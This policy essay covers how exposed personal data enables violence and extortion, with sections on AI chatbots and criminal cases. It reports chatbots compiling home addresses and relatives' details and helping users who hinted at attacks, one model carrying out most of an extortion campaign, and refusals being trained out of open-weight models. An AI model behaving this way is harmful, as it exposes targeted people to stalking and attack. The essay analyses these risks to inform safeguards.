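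Swedish police have warned that fraudsters use such directories to pick out older people. Gangs have also attacked the homes of rivals' relatives, often using teenagers recruited online who do not know the victim. In September 2023, a bomb outside Uppsala killed a newly qualified teacher who was not the intended target. Easy access to addresses helps an organiser send a stranger to a house, but does not ensure that the right person is inside.

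These individual cases do not establish that openness increased violence. Sweden's records were public long before gang shootings became much more common there in the 2010s. Fatal shootings fell after peaking in 2022, although the directories remained online. Norway and Finland also make income information public to some degree, and both have far fewer shootings. Drug markets, gang conflicts and the recruitment of children are more likely explanations for the difference.

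This does not show that openness is harmless either. From the 2000s onwards, commercial websites made the old records much easier to search, which weakened practical obscurity even though the principle of access did not change. Openness might also affect who becomes a victim without changing the total number of victims. A gang that cannot find its rival may attack the rival's mother because her address is public, and a national count of shootings would not show that she was attacked in his place.

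A better test would follow people whose exposure changed while their other risks stayed the same. Researchers could compare similar households before and after a directory published their details, or people who obtained protected addresses with applicants still waiting for them. No published Swedish study seems to have isolated the effect of exposure on violence in this way.

### The leak of Afghan applicants' data

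In February 2022, someone at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet containing far more data than they meant to send. It had details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces, and of some of their relatives. The government learned of the leak in August 2023, after part of the data appeared on Facebook. A court order kept the leak secret until July 2025 while Britain brought some of the affected people to safety.

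Such a list is dangerous because being on it reveals more about a person than a name and telephone number normally would. Here, it showed that the person claimed to have helped Britain against the Taliban, so someone who wanted revenge could use the file to identify targets. The file did not necessarily give their current locations, since many applicants had moved or gone into hiding.

The government asked Paul Rimmer, a former senior defence intelligence official, to review the danger. He concluded in 2025 that the leak was unlikely to have greatly changed the risk to most of the people named. He found little evidence that the Taliban were running a systematic campaign of revenge against former officials and soldiers. The Taliban had also inherited extensive records from the previous Afghan government, so they had other ways to find people who had worked for it or its allies. Rimmer thought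 people were unlikely to be attacked only because they were on the spreadsheet.

Later that year, researchers gave a parliamentary committee evidence against this reassuring view. The charity Refugee Legal Support and academics from Lancaster and York surveyed Afghans affected by the leak. Of 231 people who said the ministry had told them their data was in the leak, 49 reported that a relative or colleague had been killed as a result. Many others described threats or searches of their families' homes.

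The survey is important because respondents knew about events that officials in London might never hear of, but it is weak evidence about cause. People who had lost someone may have been more likely to respond, and the Taliban could have known about the victims from their jobs, their neighbours or captured records. Rimmer's conclusion has a different weakness, since an official who relies on intelligence about Taliban policy may miss local commanders acting on their own. Both findings could be partly right, because a leak might add little to the average person's risk and still lead to the deaths of a few people whom the Taliban had not previously identified.

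The spreadsheet covered people who had applied by 7 January 2022, so researchers could test the leak's effect by comparing attacks on those who applied shortly before that date with attacks on similar people who applied shortly after it. Both groups would have had much the same connection to Britain, but only the first was in the leaked file. Researchers would also need to account for how many in each group had left Afghanistan.

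### One address or several joined records

Bardo paid $250 in 1989, or roughly $650 in today's money, and Youens paid about $200 ten years later. People-search sites later cut the price to the few dollars or less that Sherman reports, so most of the drop in price came before language models. An attacker who already knows whom he wants to target can save only a little more money by using AI.

Choosing a victim from a large group takes more information than attacking a legislator who publishes a home address. Criminals in Japan gathered that information through old lists, telephone calls and visits. The spreadsheet of Afghan applicants showed who might be a target but often not where to find them. AI could reduce the work of combining such records, so it could change these crimes more than it could change an attack on the legislator.

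A survivor who has moved and kept her new address out of every directory is an important exception among known victims. Her former partner knows her name, but an ordinary lookup gives him only her old address. To find her, he may have to combine a relative's photograph, a child's new school team and a passing remark about a local shop. AI agents have made it easier to combine such details.

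## Have violent offenders used AI to find victims, and can developers prevent it?

Researchers have shown in experiments that AI agents can combine scattered personal details. Only a criminal case can show that an offender has used AI this way, and the evidence in such cases varies a lot in quality.

The best proof that an offender used AI to find a victim would be a complete chat log, from his device or the AI company's records, in which the model supplies a name or address he did not already have. The log would have to predate the attack, and other evidence would have to show that he acted on the answer. Vance Boelter's notebook falls short because it does not show where he got his victims' addresses. A judge's finding after a trial would be nearly as good as a log. A guilty plea is weaker, because a defendant can admit the crime without anyone settling how he found the victim, and an indictment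 is only an accusation. The offender's own account of a chatbot's replies is weaker still, because he can use it to shift blame to the chatbot. AI companies publish reports of misuse, but outsiders cannot check the logs behind them, and the companies usually can't see what users did after closing the chat.

### What AI did in the known cases

There seem to be no publicly confirmed cases in which AI chose the victim of a violent attack or found the victim's home. The table shows what offenders and suspects reportedly used AI for instead.

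| Case | AI's reported role | How the person knew the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking of 11 women, US, 2025 | Encouragement, and a suggestion of where to meet a wife | Met many of them at gyms |
| Bank robbery, Omaha, 2026 | Answers about police response times and the gun | Looked up directions on a map |
| Threats to kill a former girlfriend, Florida, 2026 | Unclear, because the police file lacks the replies | Had been in a relationship with her |
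| Killing of a mother and son, Massachusetts (charged) | Stories about killing the family | Own family |
| School stabbing, Finland, 2025 | Work on a manifesto and a plan | Classmates |
| Vehicle explosion, Las Vegas, 2025 | Guidance on explosives and avoiding police | Public place |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Most of the operation, including the search for weak systems | Found with AI's help |

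Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes the Finnish and Las Vegas cases. Tsui and Riess (2026) report the Massachusetts case in *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*. The teenager has pleaded not guilty.

The stalking case comes closest to AI influencing whom a dangerous man approached. Brett Dadig, a podcaster from near Pittsburgh, harassed and threatened women from five states and turned up at their homes and workplaces. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) says he relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* identifies the chatbot as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When Dadig asked it about his future wife, it replied that she would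 be fit and that he might meet her at a boutique gym. He also said on his podcast that ChatGPT was his "therapist" and had urged him to keep broadcasting because the "haters" he attracted would earn him money.

This advice was about a type of place, not a particular person. Dadig got to know several of the women by meeting them, and his fixation on at least one, a nurse at a hospital where he was a patient, had nothing to do with the advice. Much of what is publicly known about ChatGPT's replies comes from Dadig himself.

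He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison in October. The plea establishes the stalking but not how much the chatbot contributed to it. His lawyer told the court that he was severely ill at the time, and TribLive reports that he has bipolar disorder and was hospitalized three times that autumn. If the chatbot's replies did strengthen his resolve, they made him more willing to offend, and AI can contribute to violence in this way without any personal data.

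In Omaha, 23-year-old Deron Lewis-Payne threatened two bank employees with a pistol in February 2026 and left with about $9,175. He had asked ChatGPT how quickly police respond to calls and how to take the pistol apart and repair it, according to Kun.uz's *ChatGPT yordamida bankni oʻmargan amerikalik 10 yilga qamaldi* (2026), an Uzbek report based on the prosecutors' announcement. He got 121 months in prison. OECD's *Bank Robber Uses ChatGPT to Plan Crime, Receives Prison Sentence*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the chatbot's role pivotal. That seems too strong, because bank branches are easy to find and nothing published suggests that he would not have robbed the bank without the answers.

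The clearest documented use of AI to select targets was against organisations and involved no violence. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to extort at least 17 organisations over three months. The Daily Express article *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in unprecedented cybercrime spree* (2025) says Claude found weaknesses in companies' systems, wrote malicious software and sorted the stolen files to find the most valuable ones. Claude also used financial documents to estimate how much each victim might pay, and drafted the extortion emails. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though it is unclear how many victims paid.

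Setting the demand this way amounts to estimating *L*, the amount the offender hopes to take in the cost model, from the victim's accounts. Similar analysis of a stolen customer file could identify people worth robbing. But this offender never had to go near anyone, which fits the expectation that AI will change extortion by message sooner than robbery.

People have also used AI to compile personal data for harassment, as on the forum that Open Measures described.

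### Why such use could go unseen

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it looks, because police can often prove who committed a crime without learning how he found the victim. In Omaha, cameras had already recorded the robber's face, clothes and car. Ripoli (2026), in *Chiede a ChatGPT come rapinare una banca, poi viene arrestato*, reports that Lewis-Payne admitted driving the car but denied the robbery, and then agreed to a search of his phone. Police found the ChatGPT conversations in that search. If he had confessed at once, they might never have looked for them.

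A chat log can also lack the model's replies. In the Florida case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old who had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. An officer who read the logs said they contained Zhou's messages but none of the replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by USA Today. Nobody can tell from such a log whether the model supplied information, encouraged him or tried to talk him out of it.

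An AI search is even harder to trace when a crew has an organiser. If an organiser abroad uses AI to pick a house, the teenagers police arrest there may have only its address on their phones.

The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that offenders have not used AI to choose victims, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI helped choose the victim in four of the 77 incidents that French authorities recorded in the first half of 2026, and that each use had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If AI had helped in 30 of the incidents, that chance would be only about 4%, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence against routine use than against occasional use. But if each use had only a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of the 30 would be about 74%.

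The known cases also over-represent people who tell a chatbot what they intend to do, because someone who asks for an address without giving a reason attracts much less attention.

### What chatbots return when someone asks for an address

The best-known test of this is Futurism's, from December 2025, which used the free web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that, when given 33 names, Grok produced ten current home addresses, seven former addresses and four workplaces. A dozen answers gave details of somebody else, often in lists of people with similar names, and Grok refused once. These figures add up to 34, so one answer was probably counted twice.

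Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be between 17% and 47%. A stalker who knows roughly where the victim lives could rule out many of the wrong answers, but a less careful one might go to a stranger's home.

Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses, none of which the writers had requested. A kidnapper looking for a proxy victim could find this extra information more useful than the address he asked for.

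xAI's terms of service prohibited users from violating anyone's privacy. Its published description of Grok's filters, however, did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that the filters should reject. xAI did not respond to Dupré's request for comment.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined similar requests from Futurism. Sherman's test in January 2026 is weaker evidence on this point, because he asked four chatbots for "someone's" home address without naming anyone. His follow-up is more informative, because after the refusals he asked ChatGPT and Gemini where else he could look, and both described the kinds of public records and commercial services that hold addresses. Gemini named specific people-search sites immediately, and ChatGPT did so after one more question. Both warned about harassment and stalking.

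Sherman acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would also have led him to such sites. The replies would mainly help someone who does not know these sites exist, and Robert Bardo may have been that kind of offender.

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how ten chatbots respond to people who seem to be planning violence. The researchers posed as users interested in school shootings, political assassinations and bombings, and hinted at their motives. Security Management reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses.

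Most of the chatbots gave some guidance on choosing targets, and ChatGPT supplied campus maps of a high school. The test shows that hints of violence often failed to trigger a refusal, but it does not show that chatbots can locate someone in hiding, because a school is easy to find anyway. ChatGPT and Gemini were among the eight that usually helped, although both had refused to give Futurism a private address. Developers may have found it easier to train a model to recognise a plain request for an address than to recognise a dangerous user.

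Developers update their models often, so these percentages may not hold for current versions. Repeating Futurism's test with volunteers would be cheap and would show whether xAI has fixed the problem.

### Refusals and legitimate searches

Most people who want an address probably mean no harm. Reporters check whether an official lives in the district, process servers deliver court papers, and families look for relatives they have lost touch with. Their requests may be worded exactly like a stalker's. Asking for a reason helps little, because an offender can invent one, as Bardo did.

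Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that come from someone who would attack, $d$ the chance that a refusal prevents the attack, and $H$ the sum that preventing it is worth. If a refusal costs an ordinary user $c$ in time and trouble, refusing everyone does more good than harm when

$\pi \cdot d \cdot H > c$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that a refusal costs other users $20 each. If a refusal prevents one attack in ten, refusing is worthwhile if preventing an attack is worth more than $2 million. If it prevents one in 100, the threshold is $20 million.

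The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on $d$, which nobody has measured. $d$ is probably low when a people-search site sells the address for two dollars. It should be higher for an abuse survivor whose new address isn't listed in any directory, because her former partner might not be able to find it without the model.

Those are also the requests a model is least likely to recognise. An offender may find the survivor by asking several harmless-looking questions of the kind that parents and tourists ask every day. A model that refused them all would be useless for ordinary purposes. A developer could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but an offender can spread his questions over several accounts or companies.

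Developers can also make refusals less of an obstacle for people with legitimate requests. In Sherman's test, ChatGPT offered to find an official business contact or help write a message instead. Someone looking for a lost cousin could send a letter through an intermediary who does not reveal the address. A process server needs the address, so a developer could reserve such searches for professionals whose identity it has checked. But the French tax employees who supplied addresses to criminals also had authorised access, so somebody would have to audit these searches.

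Developers can limit what a model searches without having to guess the user's intentions. They could stop the model from opening people-search sites, remove private home addresses from the pages it reads, or leave out relatives the user did not ask about. Leaving out relatives would have removed some of the most dangerous material from Grok's answers with almost no loss to legitimate users. Search limits could also hinder deanonymisation, since the models Wen and Li tested failed mainly when their searches did not find the right name.

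But the filter would have to distinguish private addresses from public ones. Some legislators publish their home address on purpose, and many small businesses operate from the owner's house. Search limits also don't apply to leaked files that the user gives the model.

### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring can catch a user whose individual requests the model does not refuse. Under OpenAI's policy, staff review conversations in which its systems detect a possible plan to hurt someone, and the company may tell the police if the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

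In the Zhou case, a report from OpenAI led to an arrest. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean report, Zhou wrote about his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she went, and about waiting for her in a gym's car park and shooting her if she rejected him. He also claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. In May 2026, after OpenAI's report, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Police checked that the woman was safe and arrested him.

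Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, writes that Zhou used ChatGPT to orchestrate a kidnapping, sexual assault and murder. He admitted charges of aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation without a formal conviction. He already knew where to find the woman and gave ChatGPT that information rather than getting it from the chatbot. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the report alerted police to a specific and serious threat.

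The logs may not have reached local police quickly. Zhou began writing about the break-up in March, and in one message he said he would kill the woman before the end of the month. An offender who kept to such a deadline could act before police received the logs.

In another case, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old from ChatGPT but did not tell the police. The 18-year-old later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI said that the conversations had not shown "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to police. Security Management reports that the attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. The family of a badly wounded child is suing OpenAI, claiming that the chatbot helped with the attack and that the company knew about the planning.

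A lower threshold would catch more people like this, but it would also send police to many who were only angry or writing fiction. Suppose 100 users out of a million are dangerous, and a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 others, so reviewers would have to read about 112 accounts to find each dangerous one. Explicit threats like Zhou's are easier to screen for because few harmless users write them. A robber who only asks which people on a list are rich is much harder to spot.

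Monitoring can also harm users who pose no threat. People talk to chatbots about break-ups and violent thoughts partly because they expect privacy, and some may stop looking for help if they fear a visit from the police.

### Models outside any provider's control

None of these safeguards constrains someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. The developer can't see his conversations or close his account, and further training can remove the model's refusals. Wen and Li's results suggest that he would not necessarily lose much accuracy either.

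Running such a model takes some skill and suitable equipment, but one capable person can build a tool for many others, and a gang that can pay an insider for tax files can also pay someone to set up a model. Safeguards at the large AI companies are therefore likely to work best against people who act alone and use whatever is on their phone, as many stalkers and former partners may do.

Some of the open-weight models that Wen and Li tested could name people from training data alone, but a model will usually need a website or a file to find a private person's current address. Websites can restrict automated searches regardless of which model runs them. Sherman doubts that AI developers will support limits on copying public records, because they want to collect the same kind of material for training. Neither websites nor developers can restrict searches of a breached database that an offender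 has already downloaded.

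## Does collecting and exposing less data reduce the risk?

An organisation can't take back data that thieves have copied, but it can limit beforehand what data it holds. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and exposing no more personal data than a purpose needs. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires it. According to the text in the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles*, organisations may hold only data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", may not keep it longer than they need it, and must protect it against unauthorised access. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* adds that they must have a specific purpose for processing the data and tell people what it is.

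The legal test is whether data is necessary for a purpose, so the law does not ban any particular piece of data. A shop needs an address until the parcel arrives, and perhaps until the return period ends. French companies must also keep their accounting records for ten years, so an old invoice may preserve an address that the delivery department has deleted. An offline archive would satisfy both rules. As a safety measure, though, minimisation is judged by how much a thief could do with the file, and a company can lawfully hold a list that would be ideal for a robber.

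### One customer file

Suppose a cryptocurrency firm has 100,000 customers, 1,000 of whom are rich enough to interest a robber (the numbers are invented). Its main file contains each customer's name, home address and balance. The table shows how three changes would affect what a thief could get by copying that file and what an employee could sell from it.

| Change | Thief who copies the file | Employee who sells lookups |
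|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 rich customers with addresses | The same |
| Address deleted after delivery | 1,000 rich customers without addresses | The same |
| Balance stored separately | 100,000 addresses, 1% of them useful | Everything, if the job gives access to both stores |
| Staff can open only 200 assigned files | 1,000 rich customers with addresses | About two rich customers with addresses |

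If the firm deletes addresses, the thief still knows whom to look for. If he searched as successfully as Futurism's writers did with Grok, he would find correct addresses for about 300 of the 1,000 people. He would also collect hundreds of wrong or outdated addresses and not know which ones they were. A second stolen file with names and addresses would help him more than searching would.

Storing customers' balances separately from their addresses makes it harder for an attacker who gets only the addresses to find rich customers. If 1% of customers are rich, he would have to visit 100 homes on average to find one. But AI can infer some of the missing information. If an AI screen finds 90% of rich customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a customer it flags has a 48% chance of being rich.

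Limiting staff to their assigned files works well against an employee who sells lookups, because there is only a one-in-500 chance that she can open the file of the particular customer a criminal wants. It does not protect against someone who copies the whole database.

None of these changes hides that the people on the list own cryptocurrency. The firm can remove that information about former customers only by deleting their entire records.

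### How long an address stays dangerous

Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr, the French body that helps victims of cybercrime, reports in its *Rapport d'activité 2025* that cybercriminals pay more for recent data because they have to check whether older data is still correct. Buyers sort the files and match them with other leaks, and some resellers offer ready-made identities for use online or in the physical world.

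Home addresses stay accurate for longer than passwords, which people can change in a minute, so a short retention period removes many addresses that an attacker could still use. If a tenth of customers move each year, 53% of the addresses in a six-year-old file are still right ($0.9^6$). The Ledger leak of 2020 put hundreds of thousands of customer records online, as Olejnik describes. A company that ships a device needs the address only briefly, and deleting old addresses before the theft would have protected many customers for years.

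Customers can also withhold the address themselves. The French Interior Ministry advises them to have such devices sent to a post office box, a pickup point or a workplace. The post office box and pickup point seem safer, because an attacker can wait outside a workplace.

### Two thefts from the French tax office

Two thefts of data from the French tax administration, the DGFiP, in 2026 show that the risk depends heavily on what a file contains. The first involved Ficoba, the national register of bank accounts. According to DGFiP's *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires FICOBA* (2026), the intruder had access between 28 January and 13 February and could see names, postal addresses and account numbers, but not balances or transactions, which the register does not contain. DGFiP put the number of affected accounts at about 1.2 million.

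The second theft affected at least 678,000 people and businesses, according to RTL's *Des données "sensibles" de particuliers* (2026). In *Fuite de données de la DGFIP* (2026), the member of parliament Charles Sitzenstuhl lists taxable incomes, property addresses and floor areas, and inheritance data among the stolen records. This theft was much smaller but far more useful to a robber, who could sort people by income. Someone with only the Ficoba data would need another source to find out who was rich.

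Both intruders used stolen logins. The economy ministry told the member of parliament Hadrien Clouet, in *Piratage du FICOBA*, that the Ficoba login belonged to an official in another administration, who had access because ministries share information. The DGFiP then cut off outside access. Sharing information between ministries saves officials from collecting the same data twice, but it also gives thieves more people's passwords to steal.

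Copying 1.2 million accounts in 17 days means about 70,000 a day, far more than any official could read. A cap of 200 lookups a day would have limited the theft to 3,400 accounts. But it would not have stopped the tax employees who supplied addresses to criminals, because a few lookups can be enough for an attack. Restricting staff to assigned files is the better safeguard against that kind of misuse, with an override for emergencies and covering absent colleagues.

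Logs help only if somebody reads them. If a reviewer checks a random 2% of all lookups, the chance of seeing at least one improper lookup is 64% for an employee who makes 50 of them ($1 - 0.98^{50}$), but only 10% for one who makes five. The reviewer could concentrate on searches for judges, prison officers and cryptocurrency owners, but the office would then have to mark those people's files, which would create another sensitive list.

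The staff union CGT Finances says that in the second theft, the DGFiP detected and blocked the intrusion in late June but did not notice that data had been stolen until the hacker announced it on 12 August. The people affected therefore went about six weeks without a warning.

### Proving a fact without handing over the document

Many organisations need to know one fact about a person but collect a document that contains several others. A passport copy proves that a customer is over 18, but also shows their full name, birth date, birthplace and photograph. A government could instead issue a signed digital statement that the holder is over 18, which the customer could show on its own. Some systems use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. EU rules adopted in 2024 require member states to offer digital identity wallets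 that let people disclose only selected facts.

Accepting a proof issued by an agency instead of a passport copy would help most with ordinary shops and websites, which would no longer have passport copies to lose. It would help less with a cryptocurrency exchange, which the law requires to know who its customers are. The agency that issues the proof still holds the original data and can lose it, as the French agency ANTS did.

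### Home addresses in company registers

Since 25 August 2025, company directors and partners with unlimited liability in France have been able to hide their home addresses from the public in the company register. CCI Paris Ile-de-France's *Lettre Creda-sociétés n° 2025-14* (2025) describes the decree of 22 August that introduced this change as the government's response to abductions and attempted abductions of people who ran cryptocurrency companies. Applicants need not give a reason, according to Gendarmerie nationale's *L’occultation des données personnelles des dirigeants de société*. The registrar cannot refuse and must act within five working days. Some authorities and professions can still see the address.

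The protection applies only to people who ask for it, and it does not remove copies that companies or data brokers have already made. It also does not help a director's parents if their address is public elsewhere. Advisers disagree about whether it extends to the register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. ANSA, an association that advises French companies, says that addresses may also disappear from that register, but the accountancy firm Eurex (2025) points out that the decree did not change the law governing it.

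Self-employed people are the largest group left out. In *Protection des données personnelles des chefs d'entreprise*, the member of parliament Thierry Benoit complained that many work from home, so their business address is also their home address. The justice ministry replied in May 2026 that it would consider them in a wider reform and that they could meanwhile register the business at another address. Doing so costs money and does not remove old copies of the home address.

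Benoit also found that one official register left out the day and place of birth while another published both. Leaving out the day makes people much harder to single out, as Golle's figures show, but it protects almost nobody if another register publishes the full date.

### What journalists lose when registers close

Reporters use company registers to find out who profits from public contracts, who controlled a failed company and whether a politician has an undeclared business. A home address can help them distinguish two people with the same name, or show that dozens of companies share one nominal director. Creditors and customers with a complaint may also need to know where to send legal papers.

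A register can serve most of these purposes without a street address. It could list each director's town and a permanent number, which distinguishes people with the same name more reliably than an address does. Since 2009, the UK has let directors keep their home addresses off the public register by giving another address for legal papers. Some investigations would still be harder, such as one into a councillor who votes on planning permission next to his own house, but a reporter with a good reason could apply to see the address.

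Hiding who owns a company is a greater loss. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had given the general public access to data on beneficial owners (Wery, 2022, *La lutte contre le blanchiment ne justifie pas l’accès public illimité*). One of the owners who brought the case had argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. His fear had some basis, since a large shareholding indicates wealth, but the data the EU required registers to publish did not include a home address.

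In France, people who can show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering can now get limited information from the register, according to CNGTC's *Un décret modifie l’accès aux informations du registre des bénéficiaires effectifs*. Journalists can qualify, but they may have to know which company to ask about. In 2021, before the ruling, *Le Monde* and its partners searched Luxembourg's open register in bulk and found owners nobody had thought to look for. Removing home addresses therefore seems better than closing ownership registers, because it takes away what an attacker needs most and deprives the public of much less.

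### When the law requires the data

Data minimisation cannot stop a company from collecting data that another law requires. Anti-money-laundering rules make cryptocurrency exchanges check their customers' identities, and in the EU exchanges must keep the records for five years after a customer leaves. Under the travel rule, which has applied to cryptocurrency in the EU since the end of 2024, an exchange sending a transfer must also give the receiving exchange details of the sender and recipient. The sender's details may include a home address, though the EU accepts a date and place of birth instead. A birth date is one of the best fields for linking a person's records across datasets, although it does not reveal an address by itself.

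Since January 2026, the EU's tax-reporting directive, DAC8, has required crypto exchanges and similar companies to record customers' names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers, along with yearly totals of what they bought, sold and transferred. The first reports, due in 2027, will include total transfers to ledger addresses that do not belong to any known company, which may indicate who holds a large sum themselves. Loupia (2026) reports in *Fiscalité crypto* on a French bill that would let the tax office exchange such data with dozens of countries outside the EU.

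The tax case for these reports is strong. The US tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1% of income when their employer reports it and withholds tax, but about 55% when hardly anyone else reports it. Banks already report interest, so exempting cryptocurrency would favour people who can move their savings into it and leave everyone else to make up the lost tax. The European Commission expected DAC8 to bring in up to €2.4 billion a year.

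Identity checks also protect victims of crime, including the people whose data the exchanges collect. They help police trace a ransom to a named account and freeze the money, as the authorities did with most of the ransom in the Malaysian kidnapping. They also make stolen money harder to spend. If a launderer keeps half of the money instead of a tenth, a robber who steals $500,000 ends up with $250,000 instead of $450,000. Abolishing the checks might leave fewer files for criminals to exploit, but it might also make robbery more profitable.

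The first safety argument against these rules is that an exchange or tax office that loses a file may have to pay a fine, while the customer may face armed men at home. Customers who object can leave the regulated exchanges and hold their own keys, but then no company can delay or freeze a forced transfer. The files also mostly list people who obey the law, since people who hide their wealth from the tax office don't appear in them.

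Copying records increases the danger. If each organisation that holds a record has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 2% with one copy and about 18% with ten. The travel rule and international tax exchange both increase the number of copies.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused to suspend the decree implementing DAC8, partly because it considered the risk of a leak "very low". The lawyer Antoine Maniglier, writing for Atlantico (2026), notes that the state had admitted the summer's theft from the tax office only a month earlier. The refusal is not a final ruling on whether the decree is lawful, but the court's assessment of the risk is hard to accept after two thefts from the same tax office within a year.

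Governments could reduce the danger without giving up the tax. A tax office already knows where most residents live, so an exchange could usually send a tax number and yearly totals without an address. The address matters mainly when the number is missing or wrong, or when two countries disagree about where someone lives. The office could also store these reports separately and prevent ordinary staff from sorting them by amount. Exempting small investors would keep many people out of the reports, but a thief who obtained them would know that everyone listed had enough invested to be worth robbing.

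### Hiding balances on public ledgers

Cryptocurrency owners can hide some of what a public ledger reveals. The simplest method is to use a new address for each payment, though clustering often links those addresses to each other. Mixing services pool many people's coins so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Owners can also switch to a privacy-focused currency such as Monero.

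Lynham and Goodell argue for privacy by comparing public ledgers with cash. In the economic model they build on, a buyer who pays with cash does not reveal who they are, so the seller cannot rob them later. A payment on a public ledger is more like a credit purchase that everyone can see. The model implies that if people fear theft enough, they will make some purchases only with money that protects their identity. Privacy therefore has economic value even for people who have done nothing wrong. Lynham and Goodell also expect better analysis of payment patterns to weaken the protection people get from spreading their money over several addresses.

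The argument against financial privacy tools is that thieves use them too. The US Treasury said in 2022 that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through the mixing service Tornado Cash. The alleged launderers in the $24 million British case used Monero. From July 2027, EU rules will prohibit exchanges from offering accounts that conceal transactions, including through currencies like Monero. That should make it harder to cash out stolen money, but it will also make it harder for law-abiding owners to hide their savings from robbers.

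A possible compromise uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that coins leaving a mixing service did not come from any payment on a list of known thefts, without revealing where they did come from. This works only if someone reports the theft before the robbers withdraw the coins, and a family the robbers have tied up cannot report it.

Mixing also protects the richest users least. If 500 people each deposit the same amount, an outsider has a one-in-500 chance of guessing which depositor made a given withdrawal. Someone who makes 40 deposits in an afternoon and 40 withdrawals the next day is much easier to spot. Hiding a balance also does not help against a robber who has customer records from an exchange, or who assumes that anyone with a job in the industry is rich.

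### Has less exposure led to fewer victims?

No published study seems to have measured whether deleting data, limiting staff access or closing an address register reduces violence. The nearest evidence concerns fraud. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%. Those laws gave people a chance to react and companies a reason to take more care, but they did not require anyone to hold less data.

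In France, recorded attacks rose sharply after a decree gave directors the right to hide their addresses. The rise does not show that the decree failed, because attackers had other sources of addresses and many directors may never have applied. Researchers could compare directors who hid their addresses early with similar directors who hid theirs later. But because attacks on directors are rare, they might need years of data to detect even a halving of the risk.

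The lack of a measured effect matters less when a measure has few drawbacks. Deleting an address after delivery costs a company little, so it is worth doing even if it rarely prevents an attack. Closing an ownership register has known drawbacks for the public, so governments should have better evidence before they do it.

How much a person gains when official records show less also depends on what others can find or infer from other sources. AI could infer a company director's wealth and neighbourhood from social media posts, even if no official record showed either. Someone who posts little and whose address appeared only in the company register would gain a lot from having the address removed, if nobody had already copied it.

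## Do data broker laws and removal services work?

Data brokers are the companies most likely to have copied an address from an official register, and people-search sites will sell it to almost anyone. Some US laws now restrict this trade, and removal services charge to take their customers' details off the sites.

### How sites build profiles, and why deleted ones return

*People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) explains that people-search sites typically start from government records, such as voter lists, property filings, marriage certificates, court documents and professional licences. The sites digitise these records, link those that seem to describe the same person, and sell the resulting profiles. In 2023 a profile could cost as little as $0.95.

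Deleting a profile from a data broker's site does not delete the voter or property records used to build it, so the site may create a new profile when it next collects that data. To prevent this, the site has to keep a suppression list with enough details about people who asked for deletion to recognise them in new data. The list can still fail if a new record gives a different surname or address, because the software may treat the record as someone else's.

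Sherman describes how the journalist Mara Hvistendahl tried to remove her own details in 2020. Companies kept collecting new records and replaced the listings she had taken down. They also bought one another, so she had to keep track of who owned which site.

### The arguments for and against brokers

Broker data has many lawful uses. A bank can check whether an applicant's name, address and phone number belong together, which helps it catch people using stolen identities. Lawyers use the data to find witnesses, creditors to find debtors, and reporters to contact people.

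In congressional testimony, Sherman (2023) criticized data brokers for selling the same information to scammers and violent individuals that they sell to banks and insurers, often with little or no vetting. Some sites ask buyers to promise not to misuse the data, which he considers an absurd way to stop a stalker. He would welcome proper checks on customers, but only in addition to legal limits on what brokers may sell.

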